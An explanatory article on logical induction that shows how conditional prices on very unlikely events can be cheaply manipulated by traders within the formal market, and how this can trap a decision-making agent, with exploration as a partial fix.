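# Conditional probabilities on very unlikely events in logical induction, and how cheaply they can be manipulated

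## How a logical inductor turns bets into probabilities

Logical induction is a mathematical theory of how a reasoner with limited computing time can assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced the theory and models the reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market where computer programs bet on which statements are true. The conditional probability of A given B is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B. When B is almost certainly false, both prices are close to zero, so a small bet can change their ratio a great deal, and an agent that uses such ratios to choose its actions may choose badly.

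### Uncertainty about logic

Most people don't know whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. They could find out without any new information about the world, because the definition of pi fixes the digit and anyone can find it by computing for long enough. Uncertainty like this, about what follows from things one already knows, is called logical uncertainty. Uncertainty about a coin that has landed out of sight is different, because no amount of thinking will reveal which side is up.

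Ordinary probability theory can represent uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1+1=2" implies that it is a 7, since a provable statement follows from anything. The laws of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as whatever implies it, so a perfectly coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised this problem by 1950.

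The classic argument for obeying the laws of probability is that if someone's probabilities break them, a bookmaker can sell that person a set of bets (a "Dutch book") that loses money however things turn out. But as the philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990, the bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the customer doesn't, so being safe from Dutch books also requires logical omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues require the bookmaker to be a program that runs in reasonable time, and they count his winnings against the reasoner only if those winnings grow without limit.

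### One day in the market

Each sentence of a formal language has a share that is worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On each day $n$, the market lists a price $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$ between 0 and 1 dollar for the share of each sentence $\varphi$. This price is the reasoner's probability for $\varphi$ on that day.

At the start of each day, a "deductive process", which is like a slow and reliable proof checker, publishes a finite list of sentences that includes everything on the previous day's list. In the standard example, the list for day $n$ holds every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most $n$ characters. A plausible world on day $n$ is any assignment of true and false to all sentences that makes the whole list true and respects the ordinary meaning of "and", "or" and "not". A plausible world may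 not be logically possible. For example, until the deductive process has worked out the 87,653rd digit of pi, there are plausible worlds where that digit is 3 and others where it is 7.

A trader is a program that each day produces a strategy, a rule that turns the price history, including today's prices, into an order to buy and sell shares. For example, an order to buy three shares of $\varphi$ at 40 cents each and sell two shares of $\psi$ at 30 cents each has a net cost of 60 cents. The program's running time on day $n$ may grow only polynomially in $n$, which is the usual meaning of "efficient" in computer science. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), an abridged account of logical induction, states that this particular cutoff is not crucial to the definition.

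The strategies must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in prices makes only a tiny change in the order. This matters because orders depend on prices and prices will in turn depend on orders. Suppose a sentence $\chi$ is true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. A discontinuous trader could buy $\chi$ at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other, so it would trade at every price. A continuous trader that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must neither buy nor sell at some price in between.

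Last, an algorithm sets the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues start from trial prices $V$ and let $T(V)[\varphi]$ stand for the number of shares of $\varphi$ that the traders would jointly buy at those prices, with a negative number for sales. The trial prices then move according to

$$V(\varphi)\;\mapsto\;\max\bigl(0,\ \min\bigl(1,\ V(\varphi)+T(V)[\varphi]\bigr)\bigr).$$

Demand raises a price, supply lowers it, and every price stays between 0 and 1. This adjustment is a continuous map, so by Brouwer's fixed point theorem it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the traders jointly buy a share only if it costs 1 dollar and sell one only if its price is 0, and neither trade can make money in any world. A computer can only approximate the fixed point, so the algorithm finds prices at which the traders' joint gain on day $n$ is at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, which adds up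 to at most 1 dollar over all days.

Here, "the traders" means every efficient trader. The algorithm works through an infinite list of them, admits the $k$-th on day $k$, and runs a copy of it for each whole-dollar budget $b$, scaling the copy's orders by $2^{-k-b}$. If any trader could win without limit against these prices, one of its scaled-down copies could too, and so could the sum of all the copies. But the sum never gains as much as a dollar, so no efficient trader can win without limit. The algorithm is computable but extremely slow, and its inventors call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

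### What it takes to exploit the market

"Winning without limit" needs a definition, because many sentences take ages to settle and some never settle at all. The definition values a trader's holdings, cash and shares together, in every world that is plausible on the day in question. A trader exploits the market if these valuations, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, have a lower bound and no upper bound:

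$$\Bigl\{\ \mathbb{W}\Bigl(\textstyle\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Bigr)\ :\ n\ge 1,\ \mathbb{W}\text{ plausible on day }n\ \Bigr\}\ \text{ is bounded below and unbounded above.}$$

Suppose a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day $t$, the trader has risked at most $50t$ cents by then, and every share it buys afterward earns a sure profit of 50 cents. The trader exploits the market because its possible loss is bounded while its profit grows without limit.

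A trader can also exploit the market by betting on sentences that are never settled. Suppose the theory proves "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" but can settle neither $\varphi$ nor $\psi$, and shares in them sell for 20 and 30 cents. A trader that buys ten shares of each pays 5 dollars. Once the disjunction is on the list, this package is worth at least 10 dollars in every world that remains plausible. If the market keeps offering those prices, the trader can exploit it by buying the package again and again.

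The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A market that meets it is called a logical inductor, and the construction above shows that a computable one exists for every deductive process.

Because of the lower bound, betting against an improbable sentence ties up much more of a trader's budget than betting on it. Someone who sells a share at price $p$ receives $p$ now and owes 1 dollar if the sentence is true. As long as the sentence is true in some plausible world, the seller's holdings must be valued in that world too, at a loss of $1-p$. The pricing algorithm scales down each copy's orders so that its losses cannot exceed its budget in any plausible world, however unlikely that world is at current prices. Selling a share for 1 cent therefore ties up 99 cents of the seller's budget, for a profit of 1 cent, until the deductive process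 refutes the sentence. Buying the same share ties up 1 cent. Only offsetting positions reduce the amount tied up. For example, a trader that sells $\varphi$ at 60 cents and "not $\varphi$" at 50 cents receives 1.10 dollars and owes exactly 1 dollar in every plausible world, so none of its budget is at risk.

### Prices that run ahead of proof

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many results from this one criterion, nearly all by showing that if the prices lacked some good property, a trader could exploit them. For instance, the price of each sentence has to converge, because otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high forever. In the limit the prices also obey the laws of probability exactly, which is the main justification for calling them probabilities.

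The result that matters most for improbable conditions is provability induction. Let $\psi_1, \psi_2, \dots$ be a list of refutable sentences that a program can write out quickly, with the $n$-th taking time polynomial in $n$. Refuting them may take as long as you like. Then

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\psi_n)\to 0 \quad\text{as } n\to\infty,$$

and for a quickly written list of provable sentences the corresponding prices go to 1. So from some day on, the market gives $\psi_n$ a low price by day $n$, possibly ages before the deductive process gets around to refuting it.

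In outline, the proof for the refutable case fixes a small amount $\varepsilon$ and considers a trader that waits for a day $a$ on which $\psi_a$ costs more than $\varepsilon$, then sells one share. This puts less than $1-\varepsilon$ at risk. The trader makes no more trades until $\psi_a$ is false in every plausible world, which must eventually happen because the sentence is refutable. Its proceeds of more than $\varepsilon$ are then safe, and it looks for the next overpriced sentence. If $\mathbb{P}_n(\psi_n)$ exceeded $\varepsilon$ on infinitely many days, the trader would exploit the market by collecting more than $\varepsilon$ infinitely often while never risking as much as a dollar. Traders must be continuous, so the full proof replaces "sell if the price is above $\varepsilon$" with an order that grows smoothly as the price crosses a narrow band.

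Suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no general proof of this exists. For each particular $n$, the sentence "On input $n$ the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down and can be proved by running the program to the end. So the market comes to price the $n$-th such sentence near 1 by day $n$, however long the run would take.

When the truth values of a sequence of statements follow no usable pattern, the market's prices approach the frequency with which the statements are true. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with the digit of pi at position $\mathrm{Ack}(n,n)$, where Ack is the Ackermann function. They use this position because a trader has time to compute the $n$-th digit, while Ack grows so fast that the digit at $\mathrm{Ack}(n,n)$ is infeasible to compute for all but the first few $n$. If no efficient method predicts these digits, the price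 of "this digit is a 7" tends to 10 percent.

These guarantees concern only the long run. Provability induction gives no date by which the prices must be good, and no computable rule can determine how long a provable sentence takes to reach a price near 1, since such a rule would decide which sentences are provable. A logical inductor would even remain a logical inductor if all its prices on day 23 were changed to zero.

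### Conditional prices and refunded bets

Probability theory defines the probability of A given B as the probability of "A and B" divided by the probability of B. The conditional price copies this:

$$\mathbb{P}_n(A\mid B)=\frac{\mathbb{P}_n(A\wedge B)}{\mathbb{P}_n(B)}.$$

The conditional price of A given B is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B, with two exceptions. If the price of B is zero, the conditional price is 1. The conditional price is also capped at 1, because an immature market may price "A and B" higher than B. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a day 17 on which "A and B" costs 12 cents and B costs 1 cent, so the uncapped ratio would be 1,200 percent. They still prove that conditioning a logical inductor on a fixed sentence gives another logical inductor.

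The ratio is also the fair price of a conditional contract. The buyer pays a stake $q$ and receives 1 dollar if A and B are both true, nothing if B is true and A is false, and the stake back if B is false. The market doesn't list this contract, but a trader can build it by buying one share in "A and B" and $q$ shares in "not B".

| | One share in "A and B" | $q$ shares in "not B" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
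| A and B both true | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B true, A false | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B false | 0 | $q$ | $q$ |

The package costs $\mathbb{P}_n(A\wedge B)+q\,\mathbb{P}_n(\neg B)$. Suppose the prices of B and "not B" add up to 1, as they do to an ever better approximation in a logical inductor. Setting the cost equal to the stake gives

$$\mathbb{P}_n(A\wedge B)+q\,\bigl(1-\mathbb{P}_n(B)\bigr)=q,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{\mathbb{P}_n(A\wedge B)}{\mathbb{P}_n(B)}.$$

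If B is priced at 20 cents and "A and B" at 5 cents, the conditional price of A given B is 25 cents. To bet at that price, a trader buys one share in "A and B" for 5 cents and a quarter share in "not B" for 20 cents, and gets the 25 cents back if B is false. But the money stays tied up until the deductive process rules out the world where B is true and A is false, because that world remains plausible until then.

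A trader's strategy may add and multiply prices, but it may divide only by quantities that cannot fall below 1, so it can't compute the ratio directly when the price of B may drop to zero. It can avoid dividing by buying $\mathbb{P}_n(B)$ shares of "A and B" and selling $\mathbb{P}_n(A\wedge B)$ shares of B. The purchase costs as much as the sale brings in, and the combined trade is equivalent to buying $\mathbb{P}_n(B)$ conditional contracts, instead of one, at the current conditional price, so the bet gets smaller as B becomes less probable.

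### An agent that goes left or right

A logical inductor sets prices but does not make decisions. An agent also needs a rule for acting on those prices, and the most obvious one is to choose the available action with the highest expected utility.

Imagine an agent that comes to a fork every day and goes left or right. It may find a prize either way, and its utility is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. On day $n$ it compares the inductor's conditional price of "the agent finds the prize" given "the agent goes left" with the price given "the agent goes right", and takes the action with the higher price. Suppose "left" costs 60 cents and "left and prize" 30 cents, while "right" costs 40 cents and "right and prize" 28 cents. The agent values left at 30/60 = 0.5 and right at 28/40 = 0.7, so it goes right. If the utility $U$ can take any value between 0 and 1, the agent averages the conditional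 prices of the sentences "$U>0$", "$U>1/n$", "$U>2/n$" and so on up to "$U>(n-1)/n$", following the definition of expected value that Garrabrant and colleagues use.

Those prices of 60 and 40 cents are unlikely to last. The agent and the market whose prices it reads are both deterministic programs, so which way the agent goes on day $n$ is a mathematical fact. Suppose the agent always goes right from day 100 onwards. Then for every later day $n$, the sentence "the agent goes left on day $n$" can be refuted by running the program. These sentences are also very quick to write down, however long the program takes to run, so provability induction applies, and the price of "the agent goes left on day $n$" on day $n$ itself tends to zero. The inductor therefore eventually assigns a probability near 1 to the agent going right, before the agent has compared anything.

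Besides learning the agent's habits, a logical inductor learns to price statements about its own current prices, with an error that shrinks to zero. The agent's choice depends only on those prices. So if one action wins by a clear margin, and that margin doesn't depend on price differences too small for the traders to detect, the market can predict the choice even without a long record of the agent going right.

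An agent can defeat this by going left exactly when the price of "the agent goes left" is below 50 cents. That sentence then behaves like the paradoxical $\chi$, and its price tends to 50 cents. An agent that just takes the better action has no such safeguard.

So when the agent considers what would happen if it went left, it is typically conditioning on a false statement of arithmetic. Philosophers call a hypothetical with an impossible premise a counterpossible. Garrabrant and colleagues say a logical reasoner should give sensible answers to counterpossible questions, but describe their own theory's status on this as "interesting but unclear". The agent's rule still requires a number for left. Suppose the price of "left" has fallen to 0.04 cents and the price of "left and prize" to 0.02 cents. The agent still values left at 0.5 and compares that with 0.7 for right, but the 0.7 is the ratio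 of prices of about 70 cents and a dollar, while the 0.5 is the ratio of two prices that total less than a tenth of a cent.

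## What it costs a trader to move a conditional price

The agent's last value for going left, 0.5, was the ratio of two prices, each a few hundredths of a cent. A trader only has to change one of those prices to change the value. *Counterfactual Induction*, which proposes doing without such ratios, calls it "extremely cheap" for traders to disturb conditional probabilities once the inductor has learned to give the condition a low price. The cost follows from the definition of the ratio.

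### The cost of one share

Let $a$ be the price of "A and B" and $c$ the price of "not A, and B". B is true in exactly these two cases, so once the market has learned how "and" and "not" work, B costs about $a+c$, and

$$\mathbb{P}(A\mid B)=\frac{a}{a+c}.$$

This ratio depends only on the relative size of $a$ and $c$, so halving both prices leaves it unchanged but halves what a trader pays per share.

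Suppose $a$ is 0.00009 dollars and $c$ is 0.00001 dollars, so B costs 0.0001 dollars and the conditional price is 0.9. A manipulator, meaning a trader that trades to move a price rather than to make money, wants to lower the conditional price to 0.1. It buys shares in "not A, and B" until they cost 0.00081 dollars each, which makes the conditional price 0.00009/0.0009 = 0.1. Each share costs the manipulator less than a tenth of a cent, and it can't lose more than it paid.

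In general, let $p=a+c$ be the price of B before the manipulator arrives. To lower the conditional price from $r$ to $r'$ by buying alone, it must raise the price of "not A, and B" by

$$p\cdot\frac{r-r'}{r'}.$$

To raise the conditional price of A given B from $r$ to $r'$, a trader buys "A and B" and must raise its price by $p\,(r'-r)/(1-r')$, where $p$ is the initial price of B. This increase is proportional to $p$, so if B is a thousand times less probable, the same change in the conditional price takes a price increase a thousand times smaller.

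Now suppose B's price is 0.5, with $a$ at 0.45 and $c$ at 0.05. The conditional price is again 0.9, but the manipulator can't lower it to 0.1 just by buying "not A, and B". Since $a$ and $c$ can't add up to more than 1, buying can raise $c$ to at most 0.55, which only lowers the conditional price to 0.45. The manipulator has to sell "A and B" as well. It could, for example, swap the two prices, so that $a$ is 0.05 and $c$ is 0.45. It then risks over 500 times as much on each share it buys at 0.45 as on a share at 0.00081. On each share it sells at 0.05, it risks 0.95 dollars, over 1,000 times as much.

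So besides benefiting from low prices, a trader manipulating a price conditional on an unlikely event only needs to buy, and can leave the selling to traders who want to stop it.

### How many shares it has to buy

The total cost also depends on how many shares the other traders sell. The pricing algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues describe sets prices at which the traders' orders very nearly cancel. To hold "not A, and B" at 0.00081, the manipulator must therefore buy about as many shares as the others want to sell at that price.

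Their budgets limit how many that can be. A share sold at price $c$ ties up $1-c$ of the seller's money, so traders with $K$ dollars to risk can sell at most $K/(1-c)$ shares, unless they hold something that offsets the risk. Buying all of those shares costs the manipulator

$$K\cdot\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

With one dollar, a manipulator can buy everything that sellers with about $1,200 can offer at a price of 0.00081, or everything that sellers with $1.22 can offer at a price of 0.45.

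A formula keeps each copy of a trader within its budget in every plausible world. Take a copy with budget $b$, and let $H$ be everything it has bought and sold up to yesterday. The algorithm multiplies today's order $T_n$ by

$$\min_{\mathbb{W}\text{ plausible}}\ \frac{1}{\max\left(1,\ \dfrac{-\mathbb{W}(T_n)}{b+\mathbb{W}(H)}\right)}.$$

The denominator $b+\mathbb{W}(H)$ is the money the copy has left if the world is $\mathbb{W}$, and $-\mathbb{W}(T_n)$ is what today's order would lose there.

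Suppose a copy with a budget of 1 dollar sells one share in "not A, and B" at 0.00081. In any plausible world where that sentence is true, the copy now has 0.00081 dollars left. If it tries to sell another share at the same price the next day, and nothing has refuted the sentence, the algorithm cuts the order to about 0.0008 of a share. The algorithm does the same if the second share is in a different sentence, as long as some plausible world makes both sentences true. A copy with the same budget that buys at 0.00081 can afford more than 1,200 shares before it reaches the limit.

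The sums in this imaginary economy are small. After the scaling by $2^{-k-b}$, the budgets of all copies of the $k$-th trader total $2^{1-k}$ dollars, and the budgets of all traders total 2 dollars. If no one had yet won or lost anything and all 2 dollars went into selling "not A, and B" at 0.00081, buying every share on offer would cost about 0.0016 dollars. The eighth trader on the list starts with 0.0078 dollars, which is more than enough.

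### Why the other traders barely push back

Suppose another trader has worked out that B is false and sells a share in "not A, and B" for 0.00081 dollars. It has 0.99919 dollars at stake until the deductive process refutes B, so its return over the whole wait is 0.08 percent. If the wait is 100 days, that is less than a thousandth of a percent a day, and the trader can't use the money for anything better in the meantime.

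When B costs 0.5, a trader can expect a high return from trading against a manipulated price. Suppose it thinks "not A, and B" should cost 0.05 but finds it at 0.45. It expects to make 0.40 dollars on each share it sells, with 0.55 dollars at stake, which is a return of 73 percent. If it thinks "A and B" should cost 0.45 and finds it at 0.05, it can also buy that and expect a profit of eight times what it pays.

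| | B costs 0.0001 at first | B costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of "A and B" | stays at 0.00009 | falls from 0.45 to 0.05 |
| Price of "not A, and B" | rises from 0.00001 to 0.00081 | rises from 0.05 to 0.45 |
| Most the manipulator can lose per share it buys | 0.00081 | 0.45 |
| Most it can lose per share it sells | sells none | 0.95 |
| Expected return from selling "not A, and B" to the manipulator | 0.08% | 73% |

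A trader that believes the right conditional price is 0.9 might prefer a conditional contract, but if B is false, the contract just returns the trader's stake. So when every condition is false, a trader earns nothing by knowing the right conditional price. Traders can only make money by betting that B is false, and those who do push $a$ and $c$ towards zero without aiming at any particular ratio.

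A rival could also restore the ratio from 0.1 to 0.9 by buying. With "not A, and B" at 0.00081, it would have to push "A and B" up to 0.00729, nine times what the manipulator paid per share. To lower the ratio to 0.1 again, the manipulator would have to pay nine times the rival's price. After two moves each, B costs about 66 cents and the shares are no longer cheap for either side. But the rival also loses its money if B is false, so it has no reason to join in unless it too cares about the ratio for its own sake.

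### Adding up the losses

A return of 0.08 percent is poor, but the logical induction criterion sets no deadline for profits. A trader that could earn it repeatedly while never risking much would exploit the market. This limits how high the prices of false conditions can stay. The argument below is derived from the criterion, and the cost formulas above are derived from the definitions, so none of them is a quoted theorem.

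Let $B_1, B_2, \dots$ be conditions such as "the agent goes left on day $n$", and let $D_n$ stand for "not $A_n$, and $B_n$". Write $c_n$ for the price of $D_n$ on day $n$. Assume that

- a program can write out $D_n$ in time polynomial in $n$,
- every $B_n$ is false,
- the deductive process refutes $B_n$ after day $n$, but no more than $d$ days after it, where $d$ is the same for all $n$.

Consider a trader that sells one share in $D_n$ every day, whatever the price. By day $n$ it has received $c_1+\dots+c_n$. It might still have to pay out on the shares that nobody has refuted yet, and there are never more than $d$ of those. So in every plausible world its holdings are worth at least

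$$c_1+c_2+\dots+c_n-d.$$

This never falls below $-d$. If the prices had an infinite sum, it would grow without limit, and the trader would exploit the market. No efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, so

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}c_n<\infty.$$

A manipulator that takes the other side of this trade, buying one share in $D_n$ every day, pays $c_n$ each time and never gets anything back, so its total loss over all time is the same finite sum. Buying more eagerly can't push the loss past this bound, because the prices $c_n$ already include the effect of its own purchases. If it kept prices too high for too long, the sellers' profits would grow without limit, which the logical induction criterion rules out.

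For example, let $D_n$ cost $0.81/n^2$ dollars and "$A_n$ and $B_n$" cost $0.09/n^2$, so that the conditional price is 0.1 every day. A manipulator who buys one share in $D_n$ each day spends 81 cents on the first day, 20 cents on the second, 9 cents on the third, and about 1.33 dollars in total. The seller of those shares collects the same 1.33 dollars. Even if the seller stakes everything it has every day and the refutations arrive overnight, one dollar grows to only about 9 dollars, however long the market runs. If $D_n$ cost $0.81/n$ instead, the seller's total income would grow without limit, so under these assumptions an inductor can't keep prices that high.

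A copy of the manipulator whose budget exceeds its total loss never reaches the budget limit, even though it keeps losing money. The algorithm therefore carries out its orders at their normal weight every day from the day it admits the copy.

The finite sum limits how slowly $c_n$ can shrink but not the ratio of $a_n$ to $c_n$, because dividing both prices by the same large number does not change their ratio.

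### Slow refutations, and conditions that sometimes come true

The assumption that refutations arrive promptly matters a lot because if they take longer and longer, a trader that sells a share every day accumulates open positions and its possible loss is unbounded. It therefore has to limit its sales. Suppose the refutation of $B_n$ arrives on day $2n$ and the trader keeps only one share open at a time. Then it can sell on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. At a price of $0.81/n$, it collects 1.62 dollars in total, so it no longer exploits the market.

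Slow refutations weaken the manipulator's opponents, so prices can stay higher and the manipulator's total loss is no longer guaranteed to be finite. Provability induction still forces $c_n$ to zero, but it doesn't bound how fast. A manipulator that buys one share on each day $n$ at $0.81/n$ would lose about 12 dollars in the first million days, and its losses would grow without bound, though very slowly. To stay within a fixed budget, it too must limit its spending, for instance by refusing to pay more than $1/n^2$ on day $n$.

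If $B_n$ is true on only a few days, the daily seller loses at most a dollar for each of those days, and the prices still have a finite sum when refutations are prompt.

If B keeps coming true, a trader can profit by correcting the conditional price. Suppose that A holds nine times out of ten when B does, in no predictable order, while the market keeps the conditional price at 0.1. A trader that buys conditional contracts at 10 cents makes 80 cents on average each time B is true, and gets its stake back otherwise. If the results come in promptly and the trader keeps its stakes small enough to survive bad runs, its winnings have no limit, so an inductor couldn't maintain that price.

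Garrabrant and colleagues prove a related theorem about averages. It applies to lists of sentences where a fast program can find out whether each sentence is true before the market prices the next. On such a list, the gap between the average price and the fraction of true sentences shrinks to zero. If B is true one day in ten, this determines the long-run averages of both $a_n$ and $c_n$. But suppose B is true on only 2,000 of the first million days. An average error of 0.001 in $c_n$ adds up to 1,000 over that time, which is half the number of days on which B was true. The theorem doesn't limit how slowly the error shrinks, so it doesn't determine the ratio when B becomes ever rarer. The argument from conditional contracts avoids this problem because it counts only the days when B is true.

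### What the criterion permits

Changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor, so its conditional prices on those days can be anything. It is harder to determine whether a manipulator can keep influencing the market forever. We can again derive part of the answer by making a small change to the pricing algorithm.

Let $F$ be the sum of the scaled copies of traders that the algorithm normally sets its prices against. Suppose we add a manipulator $M$ at full strength, so the algorithm sets prices against $F+M$ instead. Together, $F$ and $M$ can gain at most 1 dollar in any world. If $M$ never loses more than $C$ dollars in a plausible world, then $F$ can gain at most $1+C$ dollars in any plausible world. If an efficient trader could exploit the market, $F$ would gain without limit, so no efficient trader can, and the new prices also form a logical inductor.

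Suppose $M$ orders ten shares in $D_n$ on day $n$ if they cost $0.005/n^2$ dollars or less, fewer at higher prices, and none at $0.01/n^2$ or above. It loses less than 17 cents in total, even if refutations are slow. The price of $D_n$ on day $n$ can't drop below $0.005/n^2$ if $D_n$ has not been refuted by then. If it did, $M$ would hold ten new shares, and in a plausible world where $D_n$ is true, they would be worth nearly 10 dollars more than $M$ paid. The other traders would have to lose more than 9 dollars in that world on a single day. They can't, because they started with 2 dollars between them and have gained at most 1.17.

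A manipulator who is willing to lose 17 cents can therefore hold up the price of "not A, and B" forever. The conditional price of A given B is at most 0.1 on any day when the price of "A and B" is no more than a ninth of the price of "not A, and B". The argument doesn't guarantee that "A and B" will stay that cheap, because another trader may be holding up its price in the same way.

The theorem that conditioning a logical inductor gives another logical inductor doesn't constrain prices conditional on a fixed B that the theory refutes. The conditioned market is a logical inductor for the theory with B added as an axiom, and that theory is inconsistent. Once the deductive process has refuted B, no plausible world is left in which to value a trader's holdings, so only the days before the refutation count. No trader's gains can grow without limit over finitely many days, so any conditional prices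 would satisfy the logical induction criterion.

None of this shows that a particular inductor has false conditional prices. The trader list contains every efficient manipulator, and for each one that buys "not A, and B" it also contains a counterpart that buys "A and B". Which of them has more weight depends on the order of the list. Garrabrant and colleagues don't specify that order or the order in which the algorithm searches through candidate prices, and both can affect the result. The algorithm is also far too slow for anyone to run it and check the prices.

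Prices conditional on a very unlikely event may also be sensible. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of Fermat's last theorem. A mathematician asked in 1993 what would follow if the theorem were false would have talked about elliptic curves that are not modular. After the proof of 1994, the formally correct answer is that everything follows, including 1=2. A logical inductor has to allow for the theorem being false until the deductive process rules that out, and if the proof takes a long time to appear, they expect the inductor's beliefs about that case to be reasonable. They have no guarantee of this, because the price of the false condition still converges to zero.

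It is also hard to say what would make a conditional price wrong once B is false. Shares in "A and B" and "not A, and B" both end up worthless, so the market's outcome gives no reason to prefer 0.9 to 0.1. Someone who calls 0.1 wrong is comparing it with a standard from outside the market, such as what the agent would have found if it had gone left. A ratio that traders settled on while B still cost 20 or 30 cents may well meet that standard. It may also stay the same as B's price falls, since nobody earns anything by changing it, but by then a manipulator can change it for a fraction of a cent.

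## How false conditional prices can keep an agent from trying an action

The agent at the fork acts on conditional prices, and its actions determine which bets ever pay out. In *What would I do?* (2020), a short talk, Garrabrant describes a case where going left always wins the prize and going right wins it half the time. Suppose the inductor prices winning at almost 0 given left and at about 0.5 given right, so the agent goes right. Everyone who bet on what would happen on the left then gets their stake back, so those who bet that left was worthless lose nothing, and the next day the agent sees the same two prices. Whether the agent ever learns to go left depends on the inductor, and Garrabrant says one can't prove that it always will.

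### A false bet that costs nothing

Suppose a trader sells, for 1 cent, a contract that is conditional on the agent going left and pays 1 dollar if the agent wins. If the agent went left and won, the trader would lose 99 cents. If the agent goes right, the contract is void and the trader breaks even. A trader that instead buys only shares in "left and no prize" loses the small amount it paid for them when the agent goes right. If it also buys enough shares in "not left", the combined bet is conditional on the agent going left, and the trader gets that amount back.

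In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) uses such a trader to build a logical inductor that keeps an agent taking the worse of two options forever. Each day the agent takes either 5 dollars, for a utility of 0.5, or 10 dollars, for a utility of 1. The hoped-for result, that the agent comes to take the 10, fails if a single trader starts with most of the market's wealth and uses conditional contracts to hold the market's estimate of the agent's utility near 0.5 if it takes the 5 and near 0 if it takes the 10. The agent then takes the 5. The trader loses nothing on the 5, because its price was accurate, and gets its stake on the 10 back, because the agent didn't take the 10. It can do the same the next day, and no other trader has enough money to move the prices much.

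The trader needs its refund before it can bet again. If the deductive process is slow to establish what the agent did, the trader can use the same strategy on a sparser sequence of days.

It is hard to know how much weight to give a construction with one very rich, perverse trader. The researcher Sam Eisenstat, replying to Garrabrant's post, says that logical inductors' dynamics are so hard to analyse that people often have to study something like a worst case. He expects problems found this way to correspond to real problems in superintelligent agents, but calls that a difficult question. The construction shows that the logical induction criterion allows the trap, but not how often an inductor would fall into it.

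Eisenstat also points out that this particular agent could easily avoid the problem, because "If the agent takes the 10, its utility is 1" has a short proof. If the market's prices were consistent with the meaning of "and", "or" and "not" every day, and every proved sentence had a price of 1, no trader could make those prices imply that the 10 was worthless. But the example represents harder problems, where the agent can't prove in time what its actions lead to and must generalise from experience.

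Another reader of the post suggested giving money to traders who bet on every action, so that no action's price could fall below some $\varepsilon$. This would keep the agent from dividing by a tiny number. Eisenstat replied that this price floor wouldn't make the perverse trader lose money, because a conditional contract is void whenever its condition is false, whatever the condition's price. The agent has to take the 10 sometimes to bankrupt the trader.

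Agents that don't use prices can get stuck too. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that looks for proofs of sentences of the form "taking the 5 yields $x$, and taking the 10 yields $y$". It takes the 5 if it finds such a proof with $x$ greater than $y$, and otherwise takes the 10. One such sentence is "taking the 5 yields 5, and taking the 10 yields 0". If the agent found a proof of this, it would take the 5 and get 5. "Taking the 10 yields 0" would then also be true, because in ordinary logic an "if" sentence with a false premise is true. So a proof of the sentence would make the sentence true, and the agent can prove that it would. By Löb's theorem (1955), any sentence for which one can prove this is itself provable. An agent that searches for long enough therefore finds the proof and takes the 5. Its proof makes the sentence true, whereas a low price in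 a market only goes uncorrected.

### Going left on purpose

The usual fix is exploration. The agent uses a small threshold $\varepsilon$, say 0.01. If the price of "the agent goes left" is below $\varepsilon$, the agent goes left, and if the price of "the agent goes right" is below $\varepsilon$, it goes right. Otherwise it compares the two conditional values as before.

This works much like the agent that goes left exactly when the price of "left" is below 50 cents. If the price stayed below 1 cent, the agent would go left every day and traders would profit by buying "left". If it stayed above 1 cent while the agent kept going right, they would profit by selling "left". So the price settles near 1 cent, and the agent goes left on roughly 1 day in 100, though it may do so many times in a row. No efficient trader can predict which days those will be.

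The trader that holds the value of left at 1 cent now loses 99 cents on every contract it has sold each time the agent goes left, which happens about 100 times in 10,000 days. However rich the trader is, it eventually runs out of money. The market then comes to price left as a sure win, and the agent goes left every day except for about 1 day in 100, when it explores by going right. The agent wins on 99.5 percent of days.

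After the talk, Ben Pace asked whether it wasn't awful to add a strange rule just to make the agent's beliefs accurate. Garrabrant agreed that it was "pretty awful", but said exploration felt like the best thing available for this problem.

### Why a fading rate is not enough

An agent with a fixed $\varepsilon$ keeps incurring losses from exploration forever, so it would be better to explore less and less. *Density Zero Exploration* (2017), which presents an idea of Garrabrant's, starts by requiring that the rate of exploration fall to zero, so that in the long run the agent loses almost nothing. It also requires that the total amount of exploration be infinite, so that a trader who makes a good action look bad every day loses an unbounded amount of money.

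If the agent explores with probability $2^{-n}$ on day $n$, the expected total number of explorations is only one, which a rich trader can afford. If the probability is $1/n$ instead, the expected number grows without limit, although it reaches only about 14 by the millionth day. So the rate $1/n$ meets both requirements.

It still fails, because a trader doesn't have to distort prices every day. In the discussion of *What would I do?*, Garrabrant describes how three traders with nearly all of the market's money could defeat it. The agent must go left on day $n$ if "left" costs less than $1/n$. The traders act only on days of the form $A(m)$, where $A$ is a fast-growing function. For simplicity, suppose these are days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on.

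- The "pessimist" uses conditional contracts to hold the agent's expected utility given left at 0.
- The "blocker" buys shares in "left" to hold their price just above $1/n$.
- The "booster" buys conditional contracts on winning given right, which holds the value of right just above 0.

On day 1,000, for instance, the agent must explore if "left" costs less than 0.001 dollars. The blocker holds the price at 0.0011, so the exploration rule doesn't apply. The agent therefore compares the two values, 0 for left and, say, 0.001 for right, and goes right.

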